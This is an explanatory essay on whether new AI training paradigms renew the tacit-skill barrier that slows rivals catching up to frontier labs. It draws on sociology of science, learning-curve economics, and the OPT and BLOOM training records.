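# Does each new AI training paradigm renew the skill barrier to catching up?

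## What is the tacit barrier, and what would count as a reset?

A few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. Other developers reach the same level some months later. Part of that delay comes from a shortage of chips, data and money. Another part may come from a lack of practical skill, because engineers who have trained a frontier model know things about the work that aren't in their papers or code. Sociologists of science call this tacit knowledge. The tacit barrier is the part of a capable rival's delay that comes from lacking this knowledge.

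Opinions differ on whether the barrier lasts. It may shrink as tools improve and developers publish their training recipes, or it may return each time the industry changes how it trains models, because a new method requires skill that nobody has had time to write down. The industry has made two such changes since 2022.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model does well at some task. Few developers describe the whole process, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes it for six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters.

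In pretraining, that model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Pretraining takes most of the computing power, so the team used small experiments to settle the main choices beforehand. Mid-training continued this training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and lengthened the text the model can handle at once. Post-training took 13.3 days and relied on reinforcement learning. The model attempted tasks in an environment, such as a sealed-off computer, a search engine or a simulated user. An automatic checker scored each outcome, and the training program adjusted the parameters to favor what had worked. The team trained five specialist models this way, merged them into one in a few minutes, and finished by training it on demonstrations of good work.

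A training paradigm is the main way developers turn computing power into new capability in a given period. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras that match the paradigms well. From 2022 to 2024, developers made progress mostly through scaled pretraining, which means training larger models on more text. The reasoning era began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Its method, reasoning RL, is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers, typically to mathematics and coding problems that a program can check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says that models trained this way start to break problems into intermediate steps. Agentic training, dominant since 2025, applies reinforcement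 learning to long tasks in which the model uses tools and acts in software, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does.

A new training paradigm adds to the earlier ones rather than replacing them. The K2-Horizon flagship went through all the stages, and pretraining still took most of its computing power. But the source of new gains changes. Karpathy attributes most of the progress of 2025 to much longer reinforcement learning runs on models of roughly unchanged size. A newcomer therefore has to learn every stage, while an established rival that can already pretrain a good model needs to learn only the newest one. The dispute about the tacit barrier mostly concerns established rivals.

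### Tacit skill

The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." (The better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell," comes from his *The Tacit Dimension*.) A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Medical students can memorize the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless to them until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

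Polanyi argues that people can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words. Instruction always leaves a gap, he says, which the pupil has to bridge by intelligent effort, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. Motion studies can narrow the gap by identifying some of the muscular acts in a skill, which helps in training. But someone who has learned all the fragments must still find the knack of coordinating them.

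Tacit skill in AI training is practical know-how that people have not written down, and partly cannot, so it spreads mainly through practice and working together. The classic evidence that lacking such skill can delay competent professionals is *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), which traces the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defense laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their staff, and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. The case is useful because it is easy to tell whether a laser works.

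Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins traced, four involved someone moving for a longer stay. Laboratories twice tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the device, and failed both times. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

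Secrecy explains some of this. Competing universities answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles never contained enough for a reader to repeat the work. But laboratories also failed after open and friendly visits, because the people who had built the lasers did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do so found it impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both of their lasers worked. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

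This is a small study of one device, and Collins concedes that the example is unusually favorable to the thesis because the field was new, so few of the scientists had picked up the craft in their training. That limits what the study can show about mature fields, but newness is the relevant condition when asking what happens just after a method changes.

### Four reasons a rival is late

A follower can be delayed by a lack of tacit skill, secret information, resources, or knowledge that an approach works. All four were present in the case of the laser. The work stayed classified for two years. The inventors had persisted despite assurances that the principle could not possibly work. Resources mattered least, since the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000 and most of it was standard in a laser laboratory.

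An algorithmic secret is a technique that its owner could easily write down and pass on but withholds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, describes some of the most valuable ideas in AI as "conceptually compact and easily transferred." Experts at a RAND workshop judged that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call, though no such leak is on record. The study's training example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to improve it. A rival that had obtained the core technique before its publication could have improved every later model it trained.

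Nobody could have passed on the laser builders' skill in a phone call, as they could a secret. A leak or an independent discovery can end a secret overnight, but the skill to use it takes longer to acquire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this by adding that a stolen recipe is useful only to an actor with enough computing power, data and engineering talent. Their term "algorithmic insight" is broader than "secret" as used here, because it also covers tacit knowledge in experts' minds. Claims about how easily "insights" spread therefore fit the transformer far better than they fit a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code.

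*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, gives an example of missing skill. Verma was training a search agent when its entropy collapsed at step 30, meaning that its outputs lost their variety and it stopped exploring new approaches. Verma had eight relevant papers open, all of them correct, but none helped that night because each held one piece of the method "with the failures edited out." Verma didn't know which remedy to try first, or which symptom points to the reward, the data or the software. Even a team with its own recipe can hit the same problem. When the K2-Horizon researchers applied their mathematics recipe to their smallest model, its entropy collapsed too, and they got past the problem by alternating between mathematics and coding.

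Verma then wrote the lessons down in a book of about 600 pages, indexed by symptom. This is codification, which means turning know-how into papers, code, tools or products that others can use without the inventors. The book suggests that much of the skill in AI training just hasn't been written down, rather than being impossible to write down, which is Polanyi's stronger sense of tacit knowledge. A stranger can also rerun a program exactly, which nobody could do with a laser, and the K2-Horizon team released its code, training logs and 380 intermediate versions of its models. But Verma worked with one or a few processors, and advice from that scale may not carry over to a cluster of thousands.

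The most obvious cause of delay is a lack of resources, since a rival that knows exactly what to do may still have to wait for chips. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year, according to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. According to Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, the top three American laboratories have vastly more resources than their followers.

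The remaining cause is not knowing whether an approach works at all. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, quotes a physicist on a laser that needs great patience to start: "Once you know it will go you can do it." The paper's main case is a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal vibrates after a knock, which Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat. A Glasgow group managed it in 1999 after exchanging visits with the Russians. Among other things, the group learned patience from a Russian visitor, who would go on making tiny adjustments for days when the Glasgow scientists would have accepted a poor result after a morning.

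In AI, a product launch can give everyone this kind of knowledge at once. Cloutier and colleagues report that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering, but o1-preview showed that a reasoning model was worth building. Outsiders could see this without learning how OpenAI had built the model.

The tacit barrier is the number of months a capable rival would still need to catch up if it had the leader's chips, data and budget, every secret technique in writing, and proof that the method works. This excludes the time the computers take to run.

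### Erosion, reset and shrinking resets

The barrier could follow three patterns as paradigms change. Under erosion, it falls steadily over the years, and a new paradigm adds little to it because most of the old skill carries over. Under reset, a new paradigm raises the barrier back to roughly its earlier height. Under shrinking resets, each new paradigm raises the barrier, but the barrier starts lower or falls faster than it did after the previous paradigm change.

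Collins describes four ways in which a difficult craft becomes routine. People who meet and work together notice what they had failed to mention. Better science makes unrecognized tricks explicit. The skill spreads from person to person while still unwritten. Someone packages the procedure in a device that takes no skill to use. These processes lower the barrier under any of the patterns, but the patterns differ in how much of that progress a change of paradigm undoes.

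| Pattern | Just after a change of paradigm | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Well-equipped rivals master the new method as quickly as they were mastering advances in the old one, largely from papers and open code. | Skill explains almost none of the remaining lag, which follows chips and money. |
| Reset | Well-equipped rivals stall for about as long as at the previous change, and hiring people from the leader helps a great deal. | The barrier has come down, but no faster than last time, and the next change lifts it again. |
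| Shrinking resets | Well-equipped rivals stall, but for a shorter time than at the previous change, or the stall ends sooner once recipes appear. | The barrier is lower than the previous one was at the same age. |

The right-hand column is hard to fill in. Reasoning RL was two years old in September 2026, well into the agentic era, so measuring how far its barrier has fallen requires looking at reasoning tasks rather than the newest models' overall rank. Agentic training won't be two years old until 2027. Telling a reset from a shrinking reset also requires comparing the height of the barrier across paradigms, and there have been only three.

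Cloutier and colleagues find that the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, reopens at the start of each era. This jump in the leader's capability is not by itself evidence of a new tacit barrier, because secrets or chips could also explain it. Cloutier and colleagues attribute the jump to promising research that other laboratories later identify and reverse-engineer, so the leader's advantage could come from keeping that research secret. In Karpathy's account, reinforcement learning used computing power that laboratories had intended for pretraining, and the laboratories with the most computing power had the most to redirect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also links the gap to how open models get their funding.

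Release dates can also misstate the gap. OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4's training to release it, so the public gap at the time was smaller than the real one. A shrinking gap doesn't necessarily mean that followers are gaining skill, either. After GPT-4, OpenAI focused more on making its next models cheaper and faster than on making them smarter, which let followers catch up while its models' capabilities barely improved. Followers can also match a stronger model's scores by training on its outputs, a method called distillation, without acquiring its makers' skill.

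Better evidence would look like the laser study. It would cover teams that had enough chips, a published recipe and proof that the method works, and show how long they still took, how often they failed, and whether hiring someone who had done it before made the difference.

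## What do theories of learning and technological change predict?

Economic and management theories of how technical skill spreads lead to different predictions about a change of paradigm. Some predict that the skill barrier will erode, because people write more down as a field matures. Others predict that a new paradigm will renew the barrier, because certain new technologies make old skill useless. A third argument is that followers gain from the change, because the leader's experience counts for less in a technology that is new to everyone.

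### Writing skill down as an investment

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, wanted to narrow economists' use of the word "tacit," which they thought was far too broad. They distinguished three kinds of knowledge: what people have already written down, what they could write down but haven't, and what nobody can put into words. Whether people write down the second kind is an economic decision. Kimble (2013), in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, quotes their rule that "the choices will depend on the perceived costs and benefits."

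Much of the work of codifying knowledge comes at the start. Before anyone can write a useful manual, a field needs shared concepts and words for them, which Cowan and colleagues call a codebook. Developing one takes time, especially when practitioners disagree about what is happening. Once it exists, recording another lesson takes much less work. Verma could report an entropy collapse in a few words because the field already had the term and a way to measure it. Cowan and Foray had already argued in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (1997) that technical change was generally lowering the cost of codification.

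The benefit of formalizing knowledge, by writing it up, setting a standard or building it into a machine, depends on how many people need it. Bessen models this in *The Two Faces of Innovation*. Teaching in person is slow because each student misunderstands different things and the teacher has to correct them one by one, so the model assumes that the average cost per student rises with class size. Formalizing the knowledge has a high upfront cost but makes each additional student cheap to teach. It pays only when the technology is good enough to attract a large market. Until then people learn from each other face to face, and it matters where they live, whom they know and which employer they move to. One of Bessen's examples is the automatic loom that the Draper Company introduced in 1895. It reduced what a weaver had to know, which suited new mills in the American South that had no experienced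 workers.

Applied to AI, this reasoning implies that the tacit barrier falls as a paradigm ages and more developers adopt it. A new paradigm could raise the barrier again. Kimble notes that a codebook is particularly hard to maintain for a new activity, whose terms haven't settled, and in Bessen's model a young technology depends on personal teaching. To conclude that the barrier keeps falling across paradigms, one also has to assume that most of the old codebook still works for the new method.

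The size of the market may matter too. According to Bessen, video recording had existed for 40 years before Sony introduced the Betamax standard in 1975. A new way of training language models has a large market from the start. If Bessen is right that a larger market gives developers more incentive to write up their methods, and the market keeps growing, they should write up each new paradigm sooner than the last. Each paradigm would then renew the skill barrier less than the one before.

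A weakness of the argument is that a company may document a method thoroughly but keep the documents to itself, because it gains from a manual its own staff can use and loses if a rival gets it. That turns tacit skill into an algorithmic secret, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. Cowan and colleagues warned of a similar mistake. *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005) explains their idea of a "displaced codebook," which a group knows so well that nobody consults it anymore. A visitor who sees no manual in use may conclude that the group relies on tacit knowledge. Some of what looks like irreplaceable experience among AI engineers may also be knowledge that has been written down.

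People can also overestimate how much of a skill written instructions capture. Kimble cites Xerox, whose early efforts to record its employees' knowledge captured how the company thought people should do their jobs but missed what they had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital.

### Changes that destroy skill

The classic theory behind a reset comes from Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* (1986), which divides major breakthroughs into those that enhance the competence of established companies and those that destroy it. A competence-enhancing breakthrough can greatly improve a technology, but it builds on what engineers already know. A competence-destroying one requires new skills and knowledge, so experience with the old technology gives little advantage.

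When a change destroys competence, the leaders have the most to lose, so a new AI paradigm that did this wouldn't necessarily renew their advantage. Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, hypothesized that a newcomer would introduce the industry's standard design after a competence-destroying change, and an established company would after a competence-enhancing one. By that logic, OpenAI's release of the first reasoning model suggests that reasoning RL built on skills the leaders already had. This is weak evidence, since it is one case, and releasing the first model of a kind isn't the same as setting the standard design.

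Old skill can even hinder a company. Rebecca Henderson, in *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation* (1993), studied companies that made photolithographic alignment equipment, which positions circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Established companies invested heavily in new technologies but were less successful at exploiting them than newcomers. But a company whose skills have become obsolete may be able to get new ones. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a comparison of two breakthroughs in anticancer drug discovery, concludes that how well companies do at research depends on their access to new competence as well as the loss of their old competence. For an AI company, gaining that access could mean hiring people who have already trained a reasoning model.

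### Seven generations of memory chips

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much experience carries over when a product changes. They followed 32 companies through seven generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip, from 1974 to 1992. As much as 90 percent of output can be defective early in a generation, and practice can reduce that to below 10 percent.

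Irwin and Klenow estimated that costs fell by about 20 percent each time a company's accumulated experience doubled. Experience in their equation is the company's own past output plus a fraction of everyone else's:

experience = own output + 0.3 × other companies' output

The 0.3, an approximate average of their estimates, means that a company learned about three times as much from making a chip as from a competitor making one. It learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. The rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, so each company learned more in total from others' production than from its own.

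Very little of this experience helped with the next generation. It made a meaningful difference in two of seven cases, the moves from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M (the names refer to how many bits a chip stores). The estimated effect was large for the 64K chip but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and it was negligible in the other four cases. Seven companies successfully entered the market with the 64K chip despite having no production experience, while five others left. Because product cycles lasted three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any advantage a government gave its chipmakers would probably be short-lived.

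These results show that skill can lose most of its value even when the new product does the same job as the old one. But the leaders had to start learning over too, and outsiders took advantage. A reset protects a leader only if it reaches the new method first and gains experience before its rivals do.

A learning curve of this shape makes such a head start valuable at first and much less so later. Suppose two companies produce at the same steady rate and learn nothing from each other, but one started 11 months earlier. With a 20 percent learning rate, when the leader has 12 months of experience and the follower has one, the follower's costs are about 2.2 times the leader's. Two years later, they have 36 and 25 months of experience, and the follower's costs are only about 12 percent higher. If the companies also learn from each other, the difference shrinks faster.

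The study's limits matter for the comparison with AI. Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using assumptions about how the companies competed and how demand responded to price. They couldn't measure research spending during production. Their method also allows each company its own constant level of costs, which could hide general know-how that a company brought to every generation. Some advantage evidently carried over between generations, because Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments made all seven. It could have been engineering skill, but also money, factories or customers.

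*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that chipmakers learned through deliberate efforts to improve yields and cut costs, rather than simply by producing more. Some of what they learned while developing a process applied only at the original site, so they lost that knowledge when they moved the process. If AI training is similar, a follower will learn more from well-chosen experiments than from running its computers for longer, and some of a leader's skill may be specific to its cluster and software.

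### How a newcomer can overtake

If a new technology devalues old experience, the best time to catch up may be right after it appears. *Catching up in technology* (Perez and Soete, 1988) argues that a change of paradigm opens a window of opportunity for countries that are behind. Everyone has to learn the new technology, so the leaders' experience protects them less. A related paper from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, adds that mature technologies "are not enough for catching up." A follower that waits for a technology to mature may find that the leaders have moved on to a newer one.

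Later work is more cautious. *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers* treats such windows as outside events whose effect depends on how companies and governments respond, so a follower may miss the opportunity. The theory also concerns whole industries and economies over decades, whereas AI's paradigms leave much less time to respond.

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) gives a mathematical model of why a leader might let a newcomer get ahead. In the model, the longer people use a technology, the better they understand it and the more they produce. But the output from any one technology has a limit, so long-run growth requires switching to better ones. Each switch temporarily reduces the user's expertise, and bigger leaps reduce it more. An expert may therefore delay switching or never switch, while someone with less expertise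 has less to lose.

An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to overtaking. With an old technology, an expert makes 100 units a day and a newcomer makes 50. Someone who had mastered a new technology could make 150, but skill with the old one only partly carries over, so the expert would start at 90 and the newcomer at 60. The expert keeps the old technology because switching would reduce output at first. The newcomer would produce more right away, so the newcomer switches, improves with practice and eventually passes the expert.

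The expert would also have been better at the new technology, at least at first. The newcomer gets ahead only because the expert doesn't switch. If both had switched on the same day, the expert would still have led, by 30 units instead of 50. A more patient expert might also have accepted a bad start to reach the higher limit.

The model predicts overtaking only if the leaders hold back from the new method, and in AI they haven't. OpenAI led in scaled pretraining and then launched the reasoning era itself. A laboratory also still needs its old skill, because the new training starts from a good pretrained model. Under these conditions, the model suggests that a new paradigm would narrow the skill gap without reversing it, unless the leader also starts practicing the new method well before anyone else.

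### Aschenbrenner's argument about secrecy

The best-known argument that a new paradigm would restore the leaders' advantage comes from *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner wrote that everything was published until about 2022, so anyone could learn that progress came from training larger transformers on internet text, and could learn many of the refinements too. As a result, a number of companies had fairly good models. But he expected the supply of text to run out. He wrote that the leading laboratories were working on new methods, including reinforcement learning and artificially generated training data, and had stopped publishing their advances.

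Aschenbrenner predicted that if the new methods didn't leak, followers would get stuck without them. A few American laboratories would have "a moat worth 10x, 100x, or more," meaning that a rival would need at least 10 to 100 times as much computing power to make up for not knowing the methods.

The figure depends on Aschenbrenner's assumption that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, two years of progress is worth a factor of about 10, and four years a factor of about 100. An advantage of this size therefore requires followers to miss two to four years of the leaders' discoveries and find no equivalents of their own. That is a strong assumption when many well-funded teams are working on the same problem.

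The switch from publishing to secrecy is plausible. Bessen describes a similar change in aviation, where inventors freely exchanged designs until powered flight was close to becoming a business, and then many of them, including the Wright brothers, turned to patents. Patents, unlike secrecy, disclose the invention, but in both cases inventors become more protective once there is money to make. This can happen whether or not the new technology requires new tacit skill.

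Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly about secrets. He compares AI laboratories to trading firms, whose employees could destroy the firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, and writes that many key algorithmic secrets "could be relayed in a short conversation." He thought laboratories could protect a breakthrough by vetting and monitoring the people who needed to know its key details, probably only dozens of them. Secrets that are this easy to pass on aren't part of the tacit barrier. The laser builders, by contrast, often couldn't pass on their skill even when they tried.

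Skill comes into the argument indirectly, through poaching. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese laboratory could offer an American researcher $100 million to switch sides, and had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had tried to recruit nearly everyone named on a Google paper on its Gemini models. A new employee brings experience as well as secrets, so successful poaching wouldn't show which the follower had lacked.

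The essay's main historical example also involves both secrets and skill. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German program turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake. Fermi's result was short enough to write on a postcard, but keeping it secret worked only because the Germans got their own measurement wrong. An AI laboratory's secrets likewise last longer when its rivals lack the skill to rediscover them.

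Aschenbrenner also forecast that, without much better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. This makes the claim about the moat hard to test, because a growing gap would have supported it, while a shrinking one could be blamed on a leak. Rivals did match o1 within months. That alone doesn't show whether they obtained OpenAI's secrets, worked out the method themselves or drew on published research, but it counts against the idea that withholding a method is enough to keep followers years behind.

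### How much old skill carries over

The theories of learning turn on how much old skill remains useful after a change. A simple formula shows why the answer can favor either side. Let *s* be the share of the skill needed for the new paradigm that carries over from the old one. An established rival is *g* months behind the leader in the old skill and *h* months behind in the new skill, because the leader started earlier. Then, as a rough average:

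tacit barrier just after the change = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

Suppose the rival is two months behind in the old skill and the leader has practiced the new one for 10 months longer. The barrier is 2.8 months if 90 percent of the skill carries over and 7.6 months if only 30 percent does. But if the rival had started on the new method six months before the leader, *h* would be −6, and with 30 percent carrying over, the rival would be 3.6 months ahead. When little skill carries over, whoever starts on the new method first has the advantage, whether that is the old leader or a follower.

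The formula is crude because a team can learn several skills at once, and one missing skill can hold up everything else. A good published recipe also reduces *h* by sparing followers some of the practice. Even a paradigm that requires mostly new skill will therefore create only a brief barrier if someone soon codifies that skill.

It is hard to guess *s* from how similar two methods are. A 256K memory chip looks like a larger version of a 64K chip, yet Irwin and Klenow found no sign that experience with one helped companies make the other. Reasoning RL uses the same chips as pretraining, the same kind of model and some of the same software, but less may carry over than these similarities suggest.

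## How was the skill of large-scale pretraining learned and written down?

Scaled pretraining is the only paradigm old enough for outsiders to trace how its skills went from unwritten lessons to textbooks. In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but did not release the training software. Two groups later built models of about the same size and documented the work. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, along with a 114-page logbook by the engineers who had kept the training going. BigScience, an open collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face helped to start, trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM on a French public supercomputer from March to July 2022 and published its own account of the training. Both teams had enough chips and a published design to follow, so their records show what else they had to learn.

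### Fitting a model onto hundreds of chips

A model this large doesn't fit into the memory of one chip. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains how BigScience spread BLOOM over 384 chips by combining three methods. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different text and synchronize after each step. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic inside each layer, and they exchange results so often that this works well only within one server. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few layers and passes its results to the next group, like an assembly line. The engineers cut each batch of text into pieces to keep all the groups busy. They had to find the right number of pieces by experiment, since too few leave chips idle and too many make each piece too small to process efficiently.

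Each group of chips also needs a similar load. BLOOM had an unusually large vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, and the table that stores it took up 7.2 gigabytes, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary layer. The engineers had to treat the table as its own layer, because otherwise the first and last chips in the line would have filled up while most of the others stayed partly empty.

NVIDIA and Microsoft had already published software for all this, but some faults appeared only when the team ran it on all 48 servers. For example, the program froze until the engineers switched off a standard time-saving feature. They found the two months before the run harder than the run itself. Meta's engineers wasted some early test runs because of a bug in their tensor parallelism code, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of course notes that draws on the logbook.

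### Keeping the run alive

During training, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It should fall steadily, but sometimes it shoots up and doesn't recover. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that when this happened to OPT-175B, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters.

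They also had to decide how far back to go when restarting training. They noticed that the loss tended to shoot up when the signals in the model's last layer suddenly grew and a value that guards against rounding errors fell to zero. They therefore restarted from points where both still looked normal. Some of their other remedies were guesses. For example, they switched to a simpler training algorithm, then switched back when progress stalled.

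Google's engineers had similar trouble with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and never found the cause. They restarted from an earlier copy of the model and skipped the text that might have set off the jump, according to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024).

Hardware broke down too. Meta used 992 chips for about two months, and failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 servers. Idle servers cost $2,500 an hour, according to the logbook. *OPT-175B*, an independent web page about the run, estimates that training was under way only 52 to 59 percent of the time. Expert teams have chip failures as well, but a team loses less time if it has learned to spot failing servers early and automate restarts.

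### Choosing the settings

Before training BLOOM, BigScience spent several months on a test model with 104 billion parameters that never trained properly. One cause was FP16, a number format that can't store anything above about 65,000, so large intermediate results overflowed. BF16, which newer chips support, takes up the same space and has a far greater range, though less precision. Meta had stayed with FP16, but BigScience switched to BF16 for BLOOM, and Hugging Face credits the change with making the training run fairly smooth.

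Another cause was a default setting. Training starts from random numbers, and NVIDIA's software drew them with a spread of 0.02 unless told otherwise. The test model couldn't get past its first few thousand steps until the team realized that this was much too large, Bekman and Foreman write. Bekman led much of BLOOM's engineering. For BLOOM, the team took a formula from an earlier 530-billion-parameter model:

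spread = √(1 / (3 × width))

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. BLOOM's width was 14,336, which gives a spread of about 0.0048. The old default was also written-down know-how. It had presumably suited smaller models, but it misled people who relied on it at a new scale.

Small test runs use little compute and can reveal some problems. Meta's engineers left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because they seemed to make training less stable at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale. But settings that suit a small model may not suit a large one, a limitation discussed in a talk on OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference. Meta's team had no time to try many settings at full size, so it stayed close to those that others had published.

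As with the lasers, it helped to know people who had done it before. Microsoft's developers spent weeks on BLOOM's needs, and NVIDIA's developers answered the BLOOM team's many questions. But most of the lessons fit into a sentence or a formula. Anyone can follow the advice to use BF16 without meeting the people who lost months because of FP16. Judging which saved copy of the model to restart from is closer to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge.

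### How long followers took to match GPT-3

In 2022 Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The first successful deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months.

Neither figure measures the tacit barrier. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips they needed. They were slower than OpenAI mainly because they hadn't seen how useful such models would be, or how predictably the models would improve with size, and so didn't know the approach was worth the money. DeepMind was quick partly because it had started scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. Google had shown less interest and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM.

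Meta's 23 months are an even weaker measure of skill, because Meta spent most of that time on other things. Cottier estimated that the project took 78 days, and the team finished training four months before announcing the model. A team that had started right after GPT-3 would probably have needed more than 78 days, since by late 2021 Meta had experience with other large models and could use software that wasn't available in 2020.

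| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Better hardware could account for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run, so the fall is weak evidence that the skill had spread. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. The estimate of GPT-3's cost is also uncertain, with a 90 percent range of $5 million to $33 million. Meta's smaller team is better evidence that the work had become easier, although Meta was copying a design that OpenAI had to develop.

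Rethink Priorities ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle for developers with less money, and expertise as the second. Cottier estimated that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more, such as four people with six months each. This modest requirement assumes a computing budget of about $10 million. With $2 million, a team would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

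Inexperienced teams waste computing power. In Cottier's illustration, an expert team runs its chips at 50 percent of their theoretical speed and spends half its computing power on the final run. A less experienced team runs its chips at 30 percent and spends only a fifth of its computing power on the final run, because it has more failures and needs more tests. It would need about four times as much chip time to produce the same model. A rich follower can therefore make up for some of the tacit knowledge it lacks by using more chips, as long as it has chips to spare.

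### From software to textbooks

Engineers built the skill into software before they wrote much of it down in manuals. NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, its program for training large models, in 2019. In 2021 its researchers explained how to combine the three kinds of parallelism across thousands of chips, filling a gap left by OpenAI, which had not described its own software. Microsoft's DeepSpeed added ways to save memory. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high school student could do it with Megatron-LM and enough money.

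That was optimistic for larger models. Sid Black, who did most of the work on a 20-billion-parameter model for the volunteer group EleutherAI, found the tools fast but frustrating and time-consuming to adapt. The skill spread quickly when more experienced engineers used them. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* describes how the company combined part of Megatron-LM with its own code for dividing up a model. Its engineers got about 17 percent more speed from each chip than NVIDIA's researchers had reported on similar hardware.

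In March 2022, DeepMind turned another piece of judgment into arithmetic. The computing power needed to train a model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens of training text

so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind trained models of many sizes, fitted a curve to the results, and showed that developers had been making their models too large and giving them too little text. Its scaling laws are usually called the Chinchilla laws, after the model that DeepMind built to test them. OpenAI had trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Using DeepMind's formula, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters and about 1.2 trillion tokens would do as well for a third of the computing power. It would also be much easier to fit onto chips.

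The BLOOM team had just begun its training run when DeepMind published these results. It was too late to change the model's size, so the team trained it on an extra 25 billion tokens of repeated text. A newcomer starting a few months later could avoid the mistake by reading one paper.

The logbooks also made failures public. *Resources* (2024), a chapter of Bekman's handbook *ML Engineering*, lists the logbooks and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn about unstable training. The handbook also contains many of the lessons from BLOOM, including the formula for setting a model's initial weights. Meanwhile, Meta had automated much of the overnight monitoring. When it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and software handled roughly 99 percent of them.

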